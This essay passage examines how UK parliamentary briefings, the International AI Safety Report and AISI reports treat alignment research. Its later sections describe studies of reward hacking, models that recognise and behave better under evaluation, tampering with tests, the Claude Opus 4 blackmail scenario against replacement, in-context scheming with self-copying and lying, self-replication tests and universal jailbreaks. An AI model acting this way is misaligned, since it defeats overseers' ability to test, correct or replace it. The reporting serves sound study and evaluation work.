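Parliament's own researchers also brief MPs and peers on AI, and three of their briefings cite very little alignment research between them. Lorna Christie wrote POST's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a POSTnote about how people can understand automated decisions. The House of Lords Library (2023) published a briefing by J. Tobin for a debate on 24 July 2023 about the risks of advanced AI. That December, six weeks after the Bletchley summit, POST published *Artificial intelligence* (Gajjar, 2023), a longer introduction to the technology in a 39-page POSTbrief.

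| Briefing | Date | References | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST, on interpretable machine learning | October 2020 | 134 | 0 |
| House of Lords Library, on the risks and regulation of AI | July 2023 | No numbered list | 0 |
| Gajjar, for POST, on AI in general | December 2023 | 169 | 3 |

The POSTnote's count of zero depends on the definition of alignment research. About 20 of Christie's sources cover explaining a model's decisions to people, which is related to interpretability, but none is mainly about unintended goals.

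### Balance in four pages

Gajjar's briefing relied on the same kind of interviews and outside review as a POSTnote. POST published the names of 11 people who helped her besides its board, and nine of them had reviewed her draft. One reviewer worked for GO-Science, whose annex she cites repeatedly. She also consulted Michael Wooldridge, the Lords committee's adviser on large language models. None of the 11 came from an AI company or an organisation devoted to AI safety.

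POST has a duty to give Parliament "independent and balanced analysis". Christie had to do this in four pages, with more than 30 references per page, so she could rarely give a finding more than a sentence.

In one passage, Christie gives both sides of the debate over whether developers have to give up accuracy to get a model that people can understand. She wrote that "some stakeholders" thought using only understandable models would sometimes limit what the technology could do, while "others argue" that there isn't always a trade-off. Her notes cite a textbook, a workshop paper and a blog post for the first view, and only one computer scientist, Cynthia Rudin, for the second.

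Rudin's evidence concerned COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts were using to help judge who would reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 100 facts about a defendant, but Rudin reported that a few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. Her result may not carry over to images or language, so "not always" is a fair summary of her position. But Christie presents her measurement as an opinion, and readers can't tell that she had compared the two methods or that part of the opposing case was a blog post.

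Gajjar did something similar with future AI, writing that experts have "varying opinions on if, how and when" human-level AI and superintelligence are achievable. In the appendix, she took her definition of superintelligence from a survey of expert opinion by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but she didn't report the survey's results. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. The figures deserve caution because only 170 people replied, less than a third of those asked, but they would have been more informative to a member than "varying opinions".

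### Explainability

Alignment researchers want to see inside a model partly to check its goals, but Parliament was first concerned mainly with what to tell people affected by automated decisions, such as someone refused a loan by a computer. In 2018, the Lords Committee on AI recommended that nobody use a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could explain its decisions. Data protection law already gave people some rights over fully automated decisions, though lawyers disagreed about whether these included a right to an explanation.

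POST describes saliency maps, counterfactual explanations and proxy models as tools that might help explain a model's decisions. A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what would have changed the result, such as a higher income. A proxy model is a simpler model that approximates a complex one's behaviour, and related techniques do this for a single decision.

Christie's source for proxy models, *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, describes one of these techniques. It works like this for a photograph:

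1. Hide different parts of the photograph at random to make many altered copies.
2. Record what the complex model predicts for each copy.
3. Fit a simple model to these predictions, giving more weight to the copies most like the original.
4. Show the parts of the photograph that count most in the simple model.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a proxy model to explain a classifier that they had deliberately trained badly. It was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it looked for snow. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and afterwards only three did. Alignment researchers want something close to this from interpretability, since the explanation revealed that the model had learned something other than its apparent task. Christie wrote that proxy models can give "useful insights" but may not fully represent the complex model. Both points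 are correct, but a member could not learn from them that such a tool had exposed a model relying on the wrong feature.

She viewed saliency maps more favourably than DSIT would three years later. She called them "particularly useful" for understanding image classifiers and didn't cite the 2018 tests that some of these methods failed. The method in one of her sources, by Karen Simonyan and colleagues, passed. Since the results were mixed, her assessment was slightly too favourable and DSIT's too harsh.

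The POSTnote also describes a 36-person citizens' jury run by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The jurors thought explanations mattered more in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare, where they put accuracy first. That preference is reasonable for a patient, but accuracy on past cases can mislead, as it did with the breast cancer software that read the diagnosis off the scan.

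### The specification problem under another name

One of Christie's examples of bias is a clear case of the specification problem, though she never mentions the problem. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Christie correctly reports that the algorithm was less likely to refer Black people than equally sick white people.

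She leaves out the reason. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospitals used this as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as sick, the algorithm rated their needs as lower. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm may have predicted costs very well, but cost was the wrong thing to predict.

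Christie came close to this when she listed the way developers optimise a system as one possible source of bias. But someone who read only her example might assume that the hospitals needed more data about Black patients, although the algorithm would have learned the same thing from more data of the same kind.

Christie also cites Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who made the connection explicitly in 2017. They argued that people need explanations from a system when they can't state everything they want from it. One of their examples is a medical system that tries to control a patient's cholesterol without considering whether the patient will stick to the treatment. Christie cites them only for the point that some systems, such as product recommenders, may not need to provide explanations.

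She also uses "gaming" differently in her POSTnote, to describe people who learn how a fraud detector works and change their behaviour to avoid it. Alignment researchers mostly use it for systems that exploit a flawed measure of success, like the robot that turned over a Lego block.

### What happened to an RLHF paper

Two of Gajjar's three alignment references are about RLHF. One of them, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

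OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, not to do what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own answers from best to worst, then used the rankings to train GPT-3 with RLHF. People preferred the answers of a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

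InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of bias, and it usually followed instructions even if the result could be harmful. When users asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

Gajjar cites the paper in a box on types of machine learning. She explains that a system receives positive values for "correct" strategies and negative values for "wrong" ones, depending on "a pre-established outcome", and that people sometimes give this feedback. The method is useful for teaching a chatbot a preferred "style, tone or format".

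Developers use RLHF because they can't define a good answer beforehand, so this description would better fit learning to play chess, where the rules establish what counts as winning. Gajjar also leaves out the reward model, so members wouldn't learn that the system is trained on scores from an imperfect copy of people's judgement rather than from people themselves. Ouyang and colleagues were trying to make a model more helpful, truthful and harmless, a more ambitious aim than improving its tone. Two pages later, Gajjar writes that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reduce inaccurate and harmful answers, but there she cites the company's announcement of ChatGPT.

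In the terms used for government papers, her citation presents RLHF as a technique and doesn't mention its limits. DSIT had warned about "known limitations" seven weeks earlier, in the discussion paper. Gajjar cites that paper three times, twice for the meaning of "frontier AI" and once for possible limits on computing power. She doesn't use the word "alignment", and the only similar word is in the title of a reference, *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation*.

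### A new paper behind an old sentence

Gajjar's third alignment reference is Anthropic's 2023 work on splitting a small language model's activity into features that people can understand. She cites it, along with two other sources, for her statement that ways to make machine learning easier to explain "include designing systems using simpler methods" and using tools to see how complex systems function.

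Christie had written almost the same sentence in 2020, and Gajjar refers readers to the earlier POSTnote. The citation is accurate, since Anthropic's work is a tool of this kind, but the sentence contains nothing specific to that work. Members couldn't learn from it that researchers had begun to study how language models work internally, or that they had so far succeeded only with very small ones. The other two sources are reviews of explainable AI, and the accompanying example is a person harmed by an automated decision who doesn't know what went wrong or who is liable. Research on the inside of language models was thus presented to Parliament as another way to explain automated decisions, like the one about the loan.

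### Why so little?

POST's two briefings discuss explainability and bias the most. Robustness gets only brief mentions, such as Gajjar's remark that robots struggle with unexpected obstacles. None of the three briefings discusses goal misgeneralisation, deception by models, or how to test what a model tends to do.

Both 2023 briefings mention existential risk without explaining how it might arise. Gajjar includes it in a list of possible harms and cites nine sources for the whole list. One is Tobin's briefing for the House of Lords Library. Tobin, in turn, took it from an article on the Forbes website by the futurist Bernard Marr, where it is the last of 15 risks. He also quoted the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the largest models and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". GO-Science later cited Tobin's briefing, so the government's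 scientists and Parliament's researchers were relying on each other's work.

Some of this research may have gone uncited in 2020 because it was too new or other scientists hadn't reviewed it. The first papers on goal misgeneralisation, for example, had yet to appear. These reasons don't explain its absence well in 2023. At least 17 of Gajjar's references are to preprints, including a study of AI's energy use that came out only the month before. Two of her three alignment sources were also unreviewed in the form she cited. Since she cited such work on energy and training methods, she could have cited it on unintended goals too.

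A better explanation is that POST mainly answers questions about how people use AI now. Gajjar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Science in Parliament*, traced the interest in AI to ChatGPT and its ability to do things like write essays. POST's other publications fit this pattern:

- In January 2024, POST covered the policy implications of AI, including privacy, liability, labour rights and copyright. The people it consulted came from bodies such as Liberty and the Trades Union Congress as well as Google DeepMind.
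- POST's *Digital technologies* page lists briefings from 2024 on AI in education, automated vehicles and AI in the workforce.
- POST published a note on AI and employment in December 2025.
- POST's *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience* (2026) is about using AI to protect critical services.

MPs receive letters from constituents and vote on bills about these subjects. However, POST seems to have noticed the gap. In June 2026, it listed a planned briefing on which AI models developers are making, what the models will be able to do, and "how safe will they be".

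That explanation is less convincing for the Lords Library, because the peers' debate was explicitly about advanced AI and its risks. Tobin wrote that he had concentrated on reports published since the start of 2023, which excluded most of the research on how AI systems acquire the wrong goals. He reported calls for research on controlling AI, but not what researchers had already found. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter, wanted more funding for technical safety research. Tony Blair and William Hague proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel, on the grounds that controlling AI was likely to remain "an ongoing research problem".

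## The International AI Safety Report and AISI's own reports

The countries at Bletchley asked for a full scientific review of advanced AI, and six months later Yoshua Bengio's team delivered an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Its more than 860 references include the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on agents that take control of their own rewards. Two of the three had already made the argument to the Commons committee, which did not cite the paper.

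### A UK publication without a UK view

AISI hosts the report's secretariat, and every edition has a number in DSIT's research series. Ministers wrote forewords to the first two. But both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair or of any government that supported it.

| Edition | Experts | Who nominated the advisory panel | DSIT number |
|---|---|---|---|
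| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 2024/009 |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 2025/001 |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 2026/001 |

The full editions are the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bengio's team also released two short updates in October and November 2025, because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up.

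A writing group drafts the text with help from senior advisers, and Bengio has the final say. For the interim report, the panel commented on the scope and later on the full draft. The chair and secretariat tried to reach consensus with the panel, and anyone who still disagreed could have a note printed at the back. Governments therefore have much less power over the text than at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

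Only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used this right in May 2024. He thought the report's tone was "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover human rights assessments and called their absence a significant omission.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next one. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition. The list includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not OpenAI. The reference lists mark many works from AI companies with an asterisk. This helps readers identify commercial interests, whereas GO-Science did not indicate which of its experts had them.

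The interim report said it would cite only high-quality sources, and its criteria included influence in the scientific community. It did not apply this criterion strictly, since it cited *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, on systems that come with mathematical assurances, at least five times. That paper appeared in the same month as the interim report and had hardly had time to influence anybody. Bengio co-wrote it with a group that included two of his senior advisers, Stuart Russell and David Dalrymple. The interim report acknowledged, however, that such guarantees were not possible with current general-purpose models.

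They also promised not to recommend policies, but they come close to doing so in the conclusion, where they use the precautionary principle to argue for an "urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

### Rewards and goals

The interim report describes alignment as making AI systems act in accordance with "their developer's goals and interests". This is narrower than DSIT's definition, which included human values. Under the narrower definition, a chatbot built to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible would be aligned if it succeeded. The report acknowledges the difficulty in a later passage on fairness, which calls the alignment problem "ill-defined" from society's point of view.

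They then separated two challenges that DSIT had treated as one: giving a system an objective that rewards the intended goal, and getting it to behave as intended outside training. For the first, they cited Pan and colleagues' study of four environments with flawed rewards. Unlike DSIT, they cited it for its main finding, that exploiting a flawed objective can become more common as systems become more capable.

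Two other works in the references explain why the problem is hard to avoid. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy for what developers want is safe to optimise. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that an agent earns by following policy π, and J_true(π) the average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

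J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Suppose a robot is meant to clean a kitchen and a bedroom, which matter equally, but is rewarded only for cleaning the kitchen. If it spends half its time on each, it earns a reward of 0.5 and does 1 unit of useful work. If it spends 60 per cent of its time on the kitchen, 20 per cent on the bedroom and the rest idle, it earns 0.6 but does only 0.8 units of useful work. The proxy reward, which counts only the kitchen, has risen even though the true reward, which counts both rooms, has fallen.

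Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, every proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Developers therefore can't expect to remove the possibility of hacking by choosing a slightly better proxy, though training won't necessarily find a policy that exploits it.

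Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the failure develops in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. In one method, the language model writes many answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. If d measures how far this selection has moved the answers from the model's original ones, the score from the large reward model followed the curve

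R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score rises to 2.5 when d is 5, then falls back to zero when d is 10. The small reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so developers who watched only that would see no reason to stop. Larger reward models delayed the fall. The experiment can't show that people's judgements would follow the same curve, since the "true" score also came from a model.

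For the second challenge, the interim report cites Langosco and colleagues' agent that ran past the coin, along with two studies of learned rewards. In one, Lev McKinney and colleagues found that a reward model that had worked for the agent it was trained with often failed when they used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model failed to generalise, which can happen without any agent learning the wrong goal. The report's chatbot example has a similar problem. Chatbots were more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training data, which shows that their safety training didn't carry over but gives little evidence of what they were pursuing instead.

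The report treated the exploitation of flawed rewards as an observed problem, because widely used chatbots told people what they wanted to hear. It described the possibility that more capable systems would pursue the wrong goal coherently and harmfully in new situations as "only a hypothesised concern to date". It also noted that some recent, more capable systems had been easier to control than earlier ones, and that nobody yet knew which way the trend would go.

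They cited a mathematical paper on power-seeking, whereas DSIT had cited Bostrom. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, for most goals, the best plan in many environments keeps more options open. For example, an agent at a fork might be able to reach one outcome by going left and any of three others by going right. If its goal assigns a value to each of the four outcomes at random, the best one lies to the right three times out of four. Being switched off resembles the left path because it leaves the agent with only one outcome.

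The interim report also gives the main objection, that developers don't choose goals at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar partly answered it in 2023 by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They found that such an agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. According to the report, this result and some early experiments support the concern, "although weakly as of this writing".

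The January 2025 edition called the two challenges goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and still described loss of control as hypothetical. It was already out of date when it was published, because the writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that beat many human experts in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that the results were relevant to several risks, including loss of control, but that there was "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks".

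By February 2026 Bengio was more definite, saying in an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article listed deception, cheating and situational awareness among the abilities that models had shown early signs of. The evidence of cheating had certainly grown, since METR and others had caught frontier models tampering with their own tests. But Bengio's remark overstates the change for deception. The interim report already cited case studies in which AI systems had misled others without prompting because it helped them reach a goal.

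### Interpretability

The interim report compared scientists' understanding of general-purpose AI to their understanding of "brains or cells" rather than aeroplanes. It said that mechanistic interpretability "has not yet been useful and competitive" with other ways of analysing models in practice. This is a stricter test than DSIT's, which asked how much behaviour researchers could explain, because the interim report also considers whether the explanations are useful.

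It cites the study DSIT had cited of a small network that learned clock arithmetic, along with a follow-up, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). In the follow-up, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same task and found that small design changes could lead a network to use a different method of addition. Some networks used both methods at once. So even a nearly complete explanation of one network may not hold for another that gives the same answers.

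A third study, by Eric Michaud and colleagues, tested a method for automatically turning small networks into readable computer programs. The method worked on 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly, solved 30 of the 62 but failed 13 of the tasks that the method had solved. This was some progress towards usefulness, though the tasks were far simpler than anything a frontier model does.

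The more scalable work used sparse autoencoders, the method behind Anthropic's 2023 study of a very small language model. An autoencoder learns to describe a layer's activity, x, as a combination of features with strengths f, from which it builds an approximation, x̂. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f|.

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives descriptions that are easier to read but leave out more of what the model is doing. Neither term measures whether a feature means anything. The writers warned of "interpretability illusions", explanations that look convincing but are misleading, and noted that there is no objective standard to compare an explanation with.

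Anthropic released *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its study of a commercial model, four days after the interim report. The January 2025 edition still described developers as understanding little about how their models work. That was fair, because developers can find millions of features in a model without knowing how the model uses them.

Two months later, Anthropic researchers made some progress on that as well by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas at an intermediate step, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is much better evidence than a plausible label because the researchers predicted a change and then produced it. But they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Of the three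 subjects followed here, a careful summary of interpretability needed the least rewriting between 2024 and 2026.

### Models that recognise a test

The interim report's section on the challenges of studying general-purpose AI covers access to models, the difficulty of predicting social effects and the need for more varied evaluators. It doesn't mention that a model might recognise an evaluation and behave differently, although GO-Science had warned of this six months earlier and Hendrycks and colleagues two years before that. The January 2025 edition defines deceptive alignment as misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears harmless. This definition covers such behaviour but is not evidence that it occurs.

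In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

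The researchers had asked the models directly, so this shows that the models can recognise a test, but not that they do so unprompted. Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave stronger evidence of that. In an automated audit, the model remarked unprompted in about 13 per cent of transcripts that it seemed to be under test. When Anthropic's researchers used interpretability methods to suppress the internal representations linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. The experiment is also a rare case where developers learned something from a frontier model's internals that they had not seen in its behaviour.

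A simple calculation shows why this matters to anyone who relies on test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of cases when it thinks they are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of

m(1 − r).

If m is 10 per cent and the model recognises four tests in five, they will measure 2 per cent. They could correct for this if they knew r, but r is hard to estimate when the model doesn't mention its suspicions. If the model recognises every test, they will measure zero however large m is.

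The October 2025 update described experiments in which models had identified an evaluation and changed their responses. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the second edition, some models can now tell a test from real use and "can alter their behaviour accordingly". The subject had been missing from the list of challenges less than two years before it appeared in the headline findings as an observed ability. Researchers had also published experiments in which models tried to evade oversight in artificial settings.

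According to the press release, models can behave worse outside tests, which doesn't mean they usually do. A model may also behave better in a test for a mundane reason, such as the prompt resembling its safety training. But the finding weakens every reassuring evaluation result, including those from AISI, which hosts the report's secretariat.

### AISI's own measurements

AISI had been testing models since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. It had mostly shared the results with other parts of government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published that December, was AISI's first public account of the trends it had observed. In 2023 the government had relied on others for evidence about what AI agents could do, but it could now cite its own.

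The result most relevant to loss of control concerns self-replication, a model's ability to set up working copies of itself without help. AISI divides this process into component tasks and tests them separately in a controlled setting. Over two years, the success rate of the best models rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. The change is striking even with the caveats, since DSIT's discussion paper had described agents that couldn't reliably list the top ten BBC news stories.

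The main caveat is that a model would need to complete all the steps. AISI had explained its tests in *RepliBench* earlier in 2025, and grouped them into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running. If a model had a 60 per cent chance in each area and one attempt at each, its chance of completing all four would be

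0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

At 5 per cent in each area, it would have been about six in a million. However, a model that fails might try again, and with three attempts at each step, its chance would rise to about 77 per cent. Neither figure is a forecast, because the attempts wouldn't be independent and the hardest step could stop the model every time. In *RepliBench*, the models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep their copies running reliably, and AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

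The number of attempts also affects what AISI's scores mean. In *RepliBench*, AISI counted a success if any of ten attempts worked. By that measure, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but so would a model that succeeds on average once in 14 attempts. This is a sensible way to look for danger, since one success could be enough, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a model is reliable.

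The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a press release, describes the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use". The results may overstate or understate what a model could do in real use, because a test environment has no security staff who might notice a model copying itself, but it may also lack tools that the model would have outside. The tests also measure only whether a model can replicate, while DSIT's argument about loss of control also required that a model would try to.

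AISI also reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, including the length of cyber tasks that models could complete without help. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in two years. Within half a year, in May 2026, AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gave a doubling time of about four months for a related measure, the length of task that models complete with 80 per cent reliability. That would mean roughly 64-fold growth in two years.

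The Lords committee had said that safeguards "can be circumvented", and AISI agreed, though its findings were more encouraging. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests, and found one for every system it tested. But the work required had increased. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The committee's statement had therefore become much less informative without an account of how much work circumvention took.

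The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Most of these concern what a model can do, or what someone could make it do. The International AI Safety Report has more on alignment itself, meaning whether models have the goals their developers intended. The trends report's focus may reflect AISI's priorities after ministers renamed it, but capabilities are also easier to measure, and tracking a trend requires a test that gives comparable numbers every few months.

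### Research that AISI pays for

AISI also does its own alignment research and funds research by others. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented AI safety via debate, which DSIT's discussion paper did not mention. In 2025 he and his colleagues published a sketch of how a developer might use debate in a safety case. The interim report describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product's risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to provide safety cases.

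The sketch concerns an AI system that does alignment research inside a company, and whose developers worry that it might quietly do the work badly. The argument needs four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest after release.
4. The setting can tolerate some mistakes.

Nobody has established all four for a frontier model. A model that recognises tests would most undermine the third, because its honesty during training would be poor evidence of its honesty afterwards. Irving and his colleagues proposed continuing to train the system while it was in use, so that there would be no clear line between training and use. Their sketch is useful mainly for showing which experiments are missing.

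AISI pays for some of these experiments through the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million, and its early backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. AISI named the first recipients in February 2026, when new partners brought the total to £27 million. This is much less than a leading company spends on a single large training run, but it is a lot for a field in which many researchers depend on a few donors.

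The fund makes the UK's citations harder to interpret. Bengio's report assesses alignment research, and he sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI supplies the report's secretariat, publishes measurements that the report can cite, and pays some of the academics whose later work the report will have to assess. A minister who quoted both the International AI Safety Report and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* on autonomy might appear to have two sources even if both reports relied on the same test.

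None of this shows that anyone has distorted a result. The scientists who write the International AI Safety Report had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues, and AISI's staff don't gain from selling models. AISI does have a reason to find danger, because alarming results help to justify its budget, but the government that employs it has a reason to prefer reassuring ones. The government called AI "central to the government's mission of national renewal" in the same press release that announced the trends. The finding that safeguards fail in every system tested is a little more believable because it is awkward for ministers who want hospitals and councils to buy those systems.

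The better reason to rely on AISI is its access to unreleased models, which it has tested with specialists in weapons and computer security whom few universities could bring together. It has also run similar tests for long enough to show a trend. The interim report complained that companies did most of the adversarial testing of their own models, and AISI has partly fixed that. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so other laboratories can build comparable tests.

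Access is also the main weakness, because companies grant it voluntarily and might withdraw it if AISI embarrassed them. AISI can't prove that this risk never affects what it publishes. Some details of tests for dangerous abilities have to stay secret, because publishing them could help an attacker or let developers train their models to pass. Outsiders can check AISI's reasoning and repeat some of its work on models already on sale, but they can't repeat a test before a model is released, when the result would be most useful to a government.

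## The human rights committee's report of 2026 and ministers' answers

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It asked the government to give AISI a legal right of access to the models that companies now let it test voluntarily. According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI. The committee also proposed a comprehensive AI bill covering every sector and a single independent body that could order a dangerous system off the market.

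The committee's proposal closest to alignment is that the bill should ban the development of very powerful systems that might evade human control, such as AGI and superintelligence, along with certain uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques. A public consultation would settle the details. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, leaves out the ban, which is the report's most drastic proposal, and focuses on discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge a decision.

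Those are its three main subjects. *AI & Human Rights* (2026), by Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor of the law firm Brabners, repeats one of the committee's examples, in which an employer uses AI to monitor a workplace and disciplines someone without good grounds.

### Loss of control and the right to life

The committee treated loss of control as a human rights matter, though a secondary one. A second law firm's summary, Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, lists the dangers to human rights identified in the report, including the spread of risks "beyond human control" and models whose behaviour nobody can fully understand or predict.

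Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, raised the right to life, the obvious connection between human rights and superintelligent AI, at a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 17 December 2025. He asked two professors how concerned they were about superintelligent AI on a scale of one to ten, according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety at the University of Louisville, answered "Eleven." Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, put himself at four or five.

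Yampolskiy compared the gap between people and a superintelligence to the gap between squirrels and people. He thought people could not anticipate what such a system would do and that the only safe course was never to build it. He put the chance of human-level AI arriving between 2027 and 2030 at about 90 per cent and called prediction markets the best tool for forecasting it.

Mollick gave the committee a reason to distrust forecasts. He said that in 2022 the best forecasters put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and insiders put it at 8 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in 2025. AI progressed faster than expected, which supports Yampolskiy's case for acting early, but the example also makes his 90 per cent figure look too precise. Neither professor gave the committee a reason to think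 that a superintelligent system would have the wrong goals, though Yampolskiy argued that nobody could control one that did.

### Testimony without a source

Yampolskiy came closest to citing alignment research when he told the committee that tests had shown existing systems "to lie, to try to escape, or to blackmail". He presented this as an established finding but named no study. Baroness Lawrence of Clarendon replied, "That is scary stuff," and the chair moved on to regulation.

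He said that companies "staple that report" about a model's problems to the model and release it anyway. He presumably meant system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) contains the best-known case of blackmail. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at an invented company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs.

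Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When it had other options, it tended to send pleas to managers instead. The result is still worrying, because nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, but the 84 per cent figure does not estimate how often it would do this in ordinary use.

A likely source for lying and attempted escape is *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research. They gave models a goal, then let them discover that their operators planned to replace them and that they could apparently copy themselves to another server. Some models tried to copy themselves, and some lied about it when questioned. These situations were also invented. Yampolskiy's sentence was defensible as a list of things models had done in tests, but the committee could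 not have learned from it how artificial the tests were.

He also said that no company had published even "a rigorous blog post" on how it would control superintelligence at any level of capability. That is a demanding standard, but he was right that nobody had shown how to do it. OpenAI had only announced a programme to research the problem, in 2023.

Two other pieces of evidence are relevant to alignment. The UK Parliament inquiry page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, lists Iulian Serban among the witnesses on 14 January 2026. He represented LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. On 29 October 2025, a witness complained that the government had no plan for the risks set out in "their own International AI Safety Report", treating the report as an established account of those risks. "Their own" overstates the government's part in the report,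 but the phrase shows how easily a publication with a DSIT number can be mistaken for an official view.

According to Mondaq, the committee attributed its statements about unpredictable and misaligned models to witnesses, and neither law firm's summary names an alignment study. This suggests that the committee relied mainly on testimony, but it may also have cited alignment studies, since such summaries usually leave out footnotes.

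### An incident as evidence

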